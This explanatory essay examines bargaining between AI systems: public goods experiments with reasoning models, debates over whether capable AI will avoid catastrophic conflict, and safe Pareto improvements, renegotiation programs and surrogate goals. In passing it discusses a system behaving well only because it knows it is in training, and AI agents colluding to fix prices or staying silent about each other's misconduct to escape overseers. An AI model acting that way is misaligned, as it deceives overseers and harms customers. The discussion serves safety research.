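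The effect on the group can still be large. When Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. The researchers hadn't told the players in advance that the game would repeat, so o1 had limited reason to cooperate at the start. But its groups kept contributing only about 20% of the time, which lowered every member's score, so a lack of skill may also be part of the explanation.

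Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar but less consistent pattern in a 15-round game. In each round, seven agents each chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Four models without explicit reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed 18.3.

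By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at the lowest, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. More reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model less generous. The extra contributions didn't make the group richer, since agents at the highest setting earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains some of the shortfall, because each punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

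All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how the reasoning models of late 2026 behave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the newest, and reasoning hardly changed its choices. Researchers could tell a current model to count only its own points in one game and only the group's total in the next. If it plays both well, its choices without such instructions reflect its disposition.

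## Would capable AI systems learn to bargain well without help?

Developers can change how well an AI system bargains, so they could treat bargaining as a safety problem in its own right. That would be a waste of effort if capable systems learned to avoid disastrous breakdowns anyway. The case for such work has four premises:

1. AI systems will bargain with one another over high stakes.
2. The skill to avoid breakdown may not come with general capability, or may come too late.
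3. Intent alignment won't fill the gap. (An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want.)
4. Work done now can make a lasting difference.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance. That might still be enough to justify the work, because the conflicts it could prevent might be extremely bad.

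In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published three posts on this question by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. They asked when technical work on conflict would achieve something that work on alignment or general capability wouldn't. They identified two requirements, each of which could be met in either of two ways.

| Requirement | One way it could hold | Another way it could hold |
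|---|---|---|
| AI systems would sometimes fight if nobody worked on the problem | No deal exists that all sides prefer to fighting | Systems able to start a costly conflict aren't always able to avoid it |
| Intent alignment wouldn't make the work redundant | Aligned systems could still enter conflicts that their overseers would reject | Developers could make conflict less likely even if alignment failed |

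Two spiteful systems may have no deal that both prefer to fighting. If each counts a point for the other as a point lost, no division of 100 points is better for both than a fight that leaves them with nothing. An even split is worth the same to them as the fight, and any other split is worse than fighting for the system that gets less.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni thought few people would deny that these conditions could hold. They expected disagreement about how likely and how large the conflicts would be, and about whether other work would do more to prevent them. They concluded that some safety research should address conflict, but allowed that alignment research might be a better use of effort.

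### Several powerful systems

The three posts assume that the stakes are high without arguing for it. Torges imagines a standoff between AI systems like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thinks that if the AI systems handled it badly, nuclear war would be the best case, and more advanced weapons could do far more damage.

Such a standoff requires at least two systems of roughly comparable power. If one developer gets far enough ahead, its system may never have to bargain with an equal. In the online discussion *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, one participant argued that slow progress and a close race make rival systems more likely. They estimated that suffering on an astronomical scale was about a tenth as likely as such rivalry, which they called a wild guess and another participant thought was too high.

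People would also have to let the systems do the bargaining. Firms already do this for supply contracts, where a mistake costs little. A government might take an AI system's advice about a border dispute and still make every offer itself. But if its rivals' systems can answer in seconds, the delay from referring each offer to a committee may put it at a disadvantage, and it may delegate more of the bargaining than it wanted to. This is a forecast about politics and the AI industry, and we can't use bargaining theory to check it.

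### Why the skill might not arrive in time

Training teaches AI systems to reach agreement, because a system that fails to agree usually earns less reward. However, Torges points out that this teaches a system to reach agreement with counterparts like those it trained with. Two systems from different developers may never have trained with anything like each other.

Training can also reward a habit that is only occasionally dangerous. Suppose a system practises on thousands of small bargains over 100 points. A flexible habit earns it 50 points every time, while a firm habit earns 52 points in 999 bargains out of 1,000 and nothing in the remaining one, where it meets an equally firm opponent. The firm habit averages about 51.9 points, so training favours it. If a clash outside training loses the system 10,000 points, the same habit averages about 41.9. Developers could correct this by making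 clashes in training as damaging as real ones, but they would have to foresee what kind of clash to include.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warned that a system might also become dangerous before it becomes good at making peace. Inspecting a copy of a rival system may not establish trust, because the rival could hand over a fake. Research on agents that read each other's code has mostly assumed that the code is genuine.

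The danger depends on how long this gap lasts. If systems can start a war three years before they can verify each other's promises, and the risk of war in that period is 2% a year, the total risk is about 6%. If the gap lasts three months, the total risk is about 0.5%. Rapid progress might therefore help by shortening the gap, but it could also raise the yearly risk during the gap by suddenly changing the balance of power.

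Early choices made in ignorance could also remain binding after AI systems become more capable. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each create a successor bound to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before either finds out. The successors could be far more intelligent than the systems that made them and still be unable to change the demand.

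People could make the same kind of mistake. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, a substitute goal that draws a rival's threats away from the system's original goals. The developers could have prevented this by adding a narrow exception to their rule, if they had thought of it.

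### The case for leaving it to the machines

Many people doubt that a superintelligent AI would need human advice about bargaining. Human researchers have already thought of several ways to make conflict less destructive, and a system much better at mathematics and strategy should be able to rediscover these and invent better ones. It would also have a strong incentive to look for them, since war destroys resources it could have used.

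Allan Dafoe, a researcher who promotes work on making AI systems better at cooperation, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. He does not necessarily accept the idea. Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI might change its own goals to bargain better. This supports the hypothesis, because a system willing to go that far would presumably also learn some bargaining theory.

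A comment on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* cites the AI 2027 forecast, in which the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI. The two sides agree on a treaty and jointly design a third system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce it. The commenter concludes that coordination should be fairly easy if researchers can solve alignment. But Consensus-1 enforces an agreement that the two sides must first reach. The forecast is also only a scenario, so it shows what successful coordination could look like, but not that it is likely.

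In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, one participant argued that if people found a way to prevent conflict between AI systems, every reasonably rational system would adopt it to avoid losing the gains from trade. Another replied that the systems should then find it themselves, which weakens the case for human research. To justify that research, its supporters would have to show that only some kinds of intelligent system avoid conflict, and that developers therefore need to make sure they build one of those.

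This is a good objection to research that only discovers useful theorems. It is weaker against work on a system's early commitments or its beliefs about others, since more knowledge might not correct either. As the 40-60 example showed, two agents can understand bargaining theory perfectly and still make incompatible demands. The objection also applies only to "sufficiently advanced" systems. Those might cooperate very well in 2050, but the first systems able to start a war might arrive earlier and fail to cooperate.

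Developers might also solve the problem without trying. Torges suggests that companies could release early systems that bargain badly with one another, then adjust each new version until they bargain well. Or many companies might use the same bargaining software because it works best. Trial and error works only if progress is slow enough for developers to apply the lessons of one generation to the next. Similar training methods may not be enough, because random differences at the start of training can lead two systems to learn incompatible bargaining rules.

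Some supporters of targeted work accept much of the optimistic view. In his agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni agrees that safe Pareto improvements "will likely be used by default". He doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because someone might rule them out by mistake, and skill at other tasks might not extend to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, even with a lot of background material, but calls this evidence anecdotal. He also thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes test cases, and is unsure how well findings about today's models will apply to later ones.

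### What intent alignment leaves out

Successful alignment would prevent many conflicts. If training accidentally makes a system spiteful, for example, the system is misaligned, and preventing this is already part of alignment research. An aligned system also has good reason to consult its overseers before doing anything irreversible.

According to Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, an aligned system will enter a conflict that its overseers would reject only if it both lacks an ability needed to reach agreement or misunderstands what they want, and fails to avoid the conflict by consulting them. For example, if the first problem arises in 10% of dangerous disputes and consultation solves it in 90% of those cases, 1% of dangerous disputes will end in such a conflict.

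A system could easily misunderstand its overseers' views on conflict in particular. It might know exactly how much a port is worth to its government, but not whether the government would give up the port to avoid a 2% risk of war. It might also not know how its overseers would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem, especially if they have never considered one.

Suppose two countries use AI systems to guard their power grids. The first government approves a policy of automatic retaliation, because it deters attacks. The second approves a policy of never backing down after retaliation, because it deters bullying. Each policy looks reasonable by itself. Then a technical fault in the second country's system looks like an attack, the first system retaliates, the second refuses to back down, and the countries end up in a war that neither government would have approved.

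The systems could have prevented this by consulting their overseers early enough. Before adopting its policy, the first system could have warned its government that the other side might choose an incompatible one, and the two governments could have compared plans. Consulting them after both policies are in force may not help.

Consultation can also fail if the overseers are dead or out of reach, or if the AI systems that advise them have gradually distorted their judgement, even unintentionally. That is why Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni judged a conflict by what the overseers would have endorsed on reflection when they deployed the system, not by what they say when the fighting starts. The overseers may also give a sensible order that the system can't carry out. If they tell it to make peace but its design prevents it from proving anything about itself, the other side may not believe its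 promises.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems will act too fast for courts, elections or diplomacy to settle the conflicts between them. It expects these conflicts because people want different things, so AI systems that faithfully serve different people will have conflicting aims. The essay argues that no AI system could settle the conflicts either, because the people affected wouldn't all have agreed to let it, so they are likely to spiral out of control.

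People could agree in advance to let an AI system mediate, as they already do with arbitrators in commercial disputes. An aligned system would slow down if its overseers wanted it to. But if it pauses for a day to consult them, the other party can use the time to commit to a position first. Overseers who foresee this might tell their system not to consult them.

Asking people also helps only if people can solve the problem. Torges points out that both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis were broadly "aligned" with human values. If AI systems had been negotiating and had referred every decision to Kennedy and Khrushchev, the two leaders would have faced the same bargaining problem.

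If alignment fails altogether, developers may still be able to make a system less eager for conflict. Suppose developers train two systems to guard vaults, then keep only the one that scores higher. Each system can then succeed by lowering the other's score, which may teach it to value its rivals' losses. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni note that developers can predict this effect without knowing what goals the systems will end up with, and can avoid it by not making the systems compete for reward. Developers would have to do this early, before a system begins to behave well only because it knows it is in training.

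People disagree about how much this would be worth. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, one participant doubted that conflict between misaligned systems would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Threatening to torture people, for example, gives no leverage over a system that cares only about paperclips. Someone replied that the danger comes from almost-aligned systems, which care enough about people for such threats to work.

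### Whether work done now would last

Even if the problem is real, researchers could leave it until they have aligned AI assistants to help them. If an assistant could answer in a month a question that would take a human team five years, the team should start now only if someone will need the answer before the assistant is ready. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni took this objection seriously and recommended setting aside questions that can wait, and working on how people should use such assistants without making bad commitments early.

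DiGiovanni's agenda also includes preparing to hand research over to AI systems. Models already help with some of the conceptual work, and he thinks the range of tasks they can do might grow quite fast. It is hard to know which tasks to trust them with, because people often can't check a philosophical argument quickly.

Torges argues that today's developers have an advantage over later, more intelligent agents because they don't yet know who would gain from a particular agreement. Suppose two developers must choose between two standards for how their systems bargain. One standard will eventually give the first developer 60 points and the second 40, and the other will do the reverse. If neither developer can tell which is which, each standard is worth an expected 50 points to both, so neither has a reason to prefer one. Once they can tell, each will hold out for the one that favours it. Torges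 adds that most people dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, which should make developers keener to avoid disaster than to win an advantage.

His own simple model is less encouraging. In a close race, each developer may settle on a design before it sees what the other has chosen. If both release new versions regularly, each may refuse to adapt for a while, hoping the other will. Agreement looks nearly certain only if one developer is clearly ahead, but then its system might be powerful enough not to need agreements. Developers may also take the problem seriously only once they can tell which standard favours them.

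Later training might also undo an improvement. When researchers trained Qwen3 to haggle in the experiments on bilateral trade, a second stage of training reversed most of the changes from the first. Developers will retrain frontier systems many times before any conflict of the kind Torges has in mind. Changes to what developers do, such as the rules they write or how they reward competing systems, could last longer than a change to any one model.

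### If progress raises the scores anyway

If more capable models already bargain better, developers could improve bargaining just by building more capable models, and safety researchers could work on something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this kind of redundancy in *Safetywashing*. They tested 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then combined each model's results into a single capabilities score using the first principal component, the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

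They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. They treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, have a correlation of about 82%. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

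| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reasoning questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Resistance to automatically generated strings of text that make models misbehave | −28.4% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for making biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They suggested that if such a benchmark really measures the safety property people care about, researchers may do better to leave that property to ordinary progress and concentrate on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models improve.

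Haggling seems to be a problem that general progress in AI will solve. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, models' negotiation scores correlated closely with their scores on a broad knowledge test, and even the low end of the plausible range for that correlation is above the 40% threshold. The comparison with that threshold is inexact because the calculation used one benchmark instead of a combined score. The correlation is weaker among the leading models of 2026, but safety researchers have little reason to help models haggle for a lower car price.

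But the argument for targeted work is about rare, severe breakdowns, which a price score hardly measures. If every model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous clash in each negotiation, and researchers ran 1,000 negotiations with each of 26 models, about 90% of the models would show no clashes. The researchers would learn almost nothing about which models are safer. They would need far more negotiations, or ones designed to make clashes likely.

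A high correlation between capability and bargaining skill also wouldn't show that capable models are safe enough. If breakdown rates were 5% for a weak model, 4% for a better one and 3% for the best, the models would rank in the same order on both measures, but a 3% breakdown rate could still be too high.

This reply doesn't justify ignoring measurements. Ren and colleagues are wary of long verbal arguments about which problems progress will solve, because such arguments often predict the results badly. People had offered similar reasons for expecting capable models to resist both kinds of trick in the table, yet one correlation was strongly positive and the other negative. So far, the arguments on both sides about whether bargaining skill will lag behind capability are also mostly verbal.

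A better test would bring together agents from different developers, let them make binding demands, and impose heavy losses when the demands clash. If clashes became steadily rarer among more capable models and almost disappeared among the best, we would have good reason to leave the problem to ordinary progress in AI capabilities. But clashes might instead become more common, just as explicit reasoning made several models less generous in the public goods games.

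### The premise that matters most

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will learn to avoid disastrous breakdowns in bargaining before they are able to cause them. If they do, aligned systems will use that skill for their overseers, and early research will have added little. If they don't, alignment won't make up for the missing skill, and later systems may inherit commitments that they can't undo.

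Both sides expect highly capable systems to bargain well most of the time, and differ mainly over how often those systems will fail. Targeted work that halved the chance of a catastrophic clash would prevent a catastrophe in one case out of 40 if that chance were otherwise 5%, but in one out of 2,000 if it were 0.1%. Leading models reached agreement in all 1,440 of their matches, which rules out a 5% failure rate for ordinary supply contracts, but not for bargains with binding demands and much more to lose.

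## Which negotiating abilities safety work could target, and the risks of doing so

Researchers working on bargaining between AI systems have to choose which abilities to improve, because an ability that helps one party may hurt the other party or people outside the talks.

| Ability | Who gains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Value claiming | The negotiator who has it | The other party |
| Value creation | Usually both parties | Outsiders whom the deal affects |
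| Avoiding breakdown | Both parties | Outsiders, if the parties agree at their expense |
| Making commitments believable | Depends on the commitment | Anyone whom the commitment threatens |

Value claiming is a poor target for safety work. If every system gets better at it, the gains largely cancel out, and tougher bargaining may cause more negotiations to break down. Firms will also pay for this ability without encouragement from safety researchers.

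Firms also have good reason to pay for value creation, and it can harm people outside the deal. When the two firms in the earlier example traded territories, each earned 80 points, but those points didn't count the effect on customers in the north and south, who were left with only one seller in each region.

Avoiding breakdowns in negotiation is a better target, since a war between two AI systems could hurt almost everyone. But a system that avoids breakdowns by accepting every demand is easy to exploit. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make breakdowns less destructive without changing who gets what.

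### A cheaper way to fail

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a territory worth 100 points. They can divide it in any way, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with −50 points. Each nation must commit to a strategy without seeing the other's. If each expects the other to back down, both may demand the whole territory and end up at war.

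Suppose the two nations agree beforehand that if their demands clash, they will leave the territory empty instead of fighting. They make the same demands as before and clash just as often, but a clash now leaves each with 0 points instead of −50. This is a safe Pareto improvement, because neither nation can end up worse off, whatever strategies they had planned to use.

An agreement to split the territory equally would not be safe in this sense. If Aliceland is 90% sure that Bobbesia will give up the whole territory, it expects 85 points from demanding everything and would refuse an equal split. It would still accept the fallback, which raises its expected result to 90 points if nobody's demands change. The nations don't have to agree on what is fair or on how likely war is.

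A more generous fallback is harder to agree on. The nations could simulate the war and honour the result, and DiGiovanni cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent. If the nations were equally strong, this would be worth 50 points to each. Bobbesia would then have little reason to accept less, so Aliceland would refuse this fallback if it expected Bobbesia to back down. If the fallback is worth nothing to Bobbesia, it never does better by refusing Aliceland's demand than by giving up the whole territory.

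### Keeping the same incentives

The fallback works as intended only if the parties keep making the same demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, tried to ensure this by preserving the structure of the original game. In their version, the two nations leave the decision to expert commissions. The parliaments tell the commissions to send only a leader, never an army, to claim the territory, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. The commissions should then make the same demands as before, but a clash does no harm. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise an army could defeat a leader.

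The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale of each side's payoffs. It needs no assumption about how often they would clash.

It may be hard to prove that a commission has the new goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards and a court could enforce. The players first promise what they will actually do after each combination of moves in a "token game". They then play the token game by writing their moves on paper.

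*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves.

| Moves | Original result (A, B) | Result with the token game (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
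| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a player who preferred to dare before should still prefer it. The extra points come from a third move, in which B concedes completely. This move gives A 8 points and B nothing, so B would never choose it without a promise. If A dares and B swerves in the token game, B really concedes and A pays B 3 points. If both dare in the token game, a lottery decides whether they really dare, with probability 5/12, or swerve, and each gets −2 points on average.

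The players can sometimes gain even without such a move. If B can't concede, they could promise that whenever both choose to dare, they will both swerve instead and pay an outsider a total of 24 points. Each still ends up at −9, so the incentives don't change, but the outsider should be willing to pay for this promise in advance. If each player chooses to dare one time in six, the promise is worth about 0.67 points, which the players can share.

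Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often safe improvements exist, using 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments between the players made them much more common and more valuable. But because a payment helps one player at the other's expense, payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, which is itself a bargaining problem.

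### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether agents would adopt a fallback individually, without first negotiating about it. They considered agents that bargain by submitting computer programs that can read one another. A simple renegotiation program works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its original plan.
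2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
3. If that result is wasteful, it compares the improvements that the two programs propose.
4. If the proposals match, it carries out its part of the improvement. Otherwise it follows its original plan.

Suppose Aliceland plans to demand 60 points and Bobbesia plans to demand 80. These demands are incompatible, but if both programs propose leaving the territory empty, each nation gets 0 instead of −50. Aliceland still demands 60 from a nation that can't renegotiate, and still fights if that nation refuses, so being willing to renegotiate doesn't make it an easier target for such nations.

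The proposals might not match, though. Aliceland might want a fallback that gives it 30 points and Bobbesia nothing, while Bobbesia wants the reverse. In a more flexible version, each program therefore lists all the fallbacks it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick a fallback that is on both lists, chosen so that no other fallback on both lists would be better for both sides.

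If Aliceland dislikes this rule, it can change its list to get the result that another rule would have given. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the nations would then expect the same results under any rule, so they would have no reason to hold out for a particular one.

Each list can also depend on the other. If Aliceland always accepted the empty territory, the rule might pick it even when Bobbesia would have accepted a fallback better for Aliceland. So Aliceland should add the empty territory to its list only when it would otherwise do worse.

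DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each party expects to do at least as well with fallbacks of this kind as without them. If all parties add them, each gets at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. For Aliceland, that deal gives Bobbesia the whole territory, so Aliceland is guaranteed only 0 points.

The guarantee is higher in another of their examples, in which two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither gets any points. Both efficient slots give each assistant at least 1 point, so each assistant is guaranteed 1 point, which they can get by falling back to the third slot.

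The guarantee rules out disasters worse for either side than complete surrender, the breakdowns that matter most for safety. It doesn't prevent all waste, though. Aliceland and Bobbesia could still leave 100 points' worth of land unused, and DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that some beliefs would lead the parties to refuse anything better.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly and choose their programs independently. Real systems might commit one after another, or be unable to verify how a rival would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds if the parties don't commit simultaneously, but he wants to check this more carefully.

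The parties must also believe that nobody will punish them for offering a fallback. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, found a flaw in the argument for this belief. The argument is that the extra options never give the other side more than it would have got anyway, except to bring it up to its guaranteed minimum. But the published program offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates in the same general way, however aggressively.

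Suppose Bobbesia would normally accept a fallback that gives Aliceland 30 points and itself 10. If Aliceland's program will accept the empty territory in any case, Bobbesia can remove the 30–10 fallback from its list and hold out for something better. At worst it gets 0 instead of −50, so it risks little. Aliceland might then get 0 instead of 30, and would have been better off if its program had not been willing to accept the empty territory.

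The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the flaw makes one of them hard to believe. The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only if the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder. This looks straightforward to DiGiovanni, but in his 2026 agenda he had not yet confirmed that it works formally.

Even a repaired program might do badly if agents use only rough information about each other, because an agent might bargain harder against every opponent that offers fallbacks without checking the conditions each one attaches. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that capable agents would protect themselves in this way.

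### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals draw threats away from what an agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares such a goal to a "honeypot".

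*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. Bob may still lose the market, but if his agent refuses and Alice burns the money, his business is unharmed.

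Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the adverts, or make it respond to burning $99 as it would to $100 of adverts. Too large a discount would be expensive, as a calculation based on *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows. If the parties settle a threat by Nash's solution, the victim pays:

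payment = credibility × (harm to the victim − cost to the threatener) / 2

Suppose a fully credible threat would do 100 points of harm, and the threatener would lose 20 points by carrying it out. The victim pays 40 points. If the threatener would lose only 19 points by carrying out the harmless threat, the payment rises to 40.5, and if it would lose only 10, the payment rises to 45. The exact amounts depend on what the parties expect to happen if they fail to agree, which is open to debate.

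Bob also has to guess how attractive each threat is to Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann treats this lack of information as a key obstacle. If Bob's discount is too small, Alice may still threaten to run the adverts, and if it is too large, he gives up more than he needs to. She must also believe that his agent cares about the money, or she has no reason to threaten to burn it.

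Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal and tested them on 101 scenarios with matching ordinary and harmless threats. The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the model's instructions. Another was to train the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The third used three separate prompts, in which the model checked for a harmless threat, rewrote any it found as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

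The separation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in to it. Training and the three-step method both matched the model's ordinary responses much better than instructions alone did. (A fourth method added special training for the rewriting step.)

The researchers also checked for side effects, such as a model trying to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat, and ran general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The three-step method did best on these checks because it leaves the model's response unchanged when it finds no harmless threat. Training and simple instructions sometimes had strong unwanted effects.

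These experiments test separability more directly than the haggling studies did, because they measured general abilities as well as bargaining. They suggest that developers can change how a model responds to threats without changing much else. But they changed only that narrow response, not the model's overall negotiating skill, and the training experiments used the much older GPT-3.5.

### Tests for rash commitments

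A system can benefit from these methods only if it hasn't already made a commitment that rules them out. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore proposes testing whether models recommend such commitments, including when a user asks for one. For example, a user might ask how to show a rival that their demand is final. A careless model would suggest permanently binding a successor to the demand, while a better one would first look for a commitment that allowed a fallback.

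Other planned tests would check whether models understand what counts as a safe Pareto improvement, and whether they are overconfident about questions experts still dispute. They would also check whether a model with enough time and the right tools looks for useful information before it commits. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents.

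The tests could also show whether poor reasoning about these methods is as common as DiGiovanni's informal experience suggests. If it is, one easy remedy would be to give models good explanations of the methods while they work or in their training data. DiGiovanni focuses on clear mistakes because trying to change a model's general bargaining behaviour could have large unintended effects.

### Agreements between developers

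Even if each system reasoned better, the systems' demands might still be incompatible. Developers could help by agreeing on standards before they can tell which one would favour them. Torges thinks this timing would make agreement easier. He suggests they could choose a shared measure of a good joint outcome and rules for identifying and punishing a system that breaks an agreement. They could also give the people who train their systems the same instructions about which bargaining behaviour to approve. An exact match would matter less if the systems were norm-adaptive, meaning that they accept several standards of fairness.

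Developers could also build one joint system, which would remove the need for separate systems to bargain. Torges tends to favour this in a close race, but it requires developers to combine their teams and keep the arrangement working. A shared standard is easier to maintain, because a developer that abandons it makes its own system more likely to clash with others. Torges knew of no case in which organisations had merged just to solve a coordination problem. Countries have built expensive projects together, such as the International Space Station, but mainly to share costs or expertise.

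Developers could also let their systems practise against one another before release. To prevent conflict between AI systems, a regulator could go further and require developers to prove that each new system is compatible with existing ones. But later systems would then have to adapt to the first, so developers might race even harder to build and release theirs first and set the standard.

### Stronger threats and higher demands

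The ability to make believable commitments can help agents keep promises, but it also makes their threats more effective. Suppose carrying out a threat would harm the target by 100 points and the threatener by 20. By the formula above, the threatener extracts 10 points if the threat is 25% credible and 40 points if it is fully credible. Researchers who develop general tools for commitment may therefore help extortionists as much as peacemakers.

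Safety researchers could reduce the risk of enabling threats by focusing on commitments that take effect only if the other side makes a matching one, as renegotiation programs do. They can't remove the risk entirely, because tools that let one agent verify another's promise will often let it verify a threat too.

A less damaging fallback can also lead agents to take more risks. In the 40-60 game, suppose each agent loses 50 points in a clash, as in the war over the territory, and each agent's estimate of the chance that the other will demand 40 is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

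| | Chance of a clash | Average points for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| A clash costs each side 50 points | 3.3% | 40 |
| Fallback worth 0, with the same demands as before | 3.3% | 41.7 |
| Fallback worth 0, with demands adjusted to it | 11.1% | 40 |

If the agents keep their old demands, the fallback gains each of them 1.7 points on average. But when agents lose less from a clash, demanding 60 is worthwhile at lower estimates, and the extra clashes cancel the whole gain. These clashes also increase the danger if the fallback sometimes fails and a real war follows.

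An agent could promise to make the same demand whether or not the other side accepts the fallback. The other side then loses nothing by accepting, but the agent may already have chosen a higher demand because it expected the fallback to be available. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its opponent accepts the fallback, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse.

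A stricter rule would keep the demand at 50% in that case. Under this rule, expecting a fallback also wouldn't make an agent more likely to end up in a real conflict with an opponent that refused one. Researchers disagree about whether the rule is necessary, and it may be hard to follow. Oesterheld points out that someone who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime.

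For the same reason, an agent should probably adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other commitments. It then chooses its demands while it still cares about the threats they might provoke. If it chooses them after arranging for all threats to be harmless, it has less reason to be careful.

### Collusion and unequal agents

AI systems can also cooperate too well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways that groups of AI agents can fail. Work that reduces the first two could make collusion easier.

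Two agents in the prisoner's dilemma can each commit to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment. Two firms' pricing agents could use this method to keep prices high, with no risk that one would secretly undercut the other. Two AI systems that were supposed to report each other's misconduct could likewise agree to stay silent. In both cases, the agents would gain by their own standards, but customers or overseers would be worse off.

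Safety researchers could work only on replacing destructive outcomes, such as by having agents leave a disputed territory empty instead of fighting over it, rather than on making agents more cooperative in general. This ability would be of little use to a cartel, which would benefit far more from a tool for enforcing any agreement. Developers could also require agents to make their agreements readable to overseers, though agents that wanted to collude would have reason to hide them.

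A safe Pareto improvement benefits misaligned systems as well as aligned ones. DiGiovanni sees this as an advantage, because a misaligned system helping with the research would have no clear reason to sabotage it. But two misaligned systems might settle a dispute over resources that people need, leaving people with nothing. Such a settlement could still be better for people than a war between the systems, depending on what each side would have done with the resources and how much the war would have destroyed.

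Better negotiating agents could also widen the gap between people who can afford them and people who can't. In Project Deal, users with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. Training that rewards an agent only for its own user's gains would probably make such gaps larger, because the agent can raise its score by taking more from the other side.

Rewarding agents for increasing the total surplus or avoiding severe breakdowns would add less to this inequality, since one party's better agent could then help the other party too. But customers will usually prefer the agent that gets them a better price. Safety researchers may therefore be able to avoid adding to the inequality themselves, but they are unlikely to stop firms from selling agents that bargain better to those who can pay.
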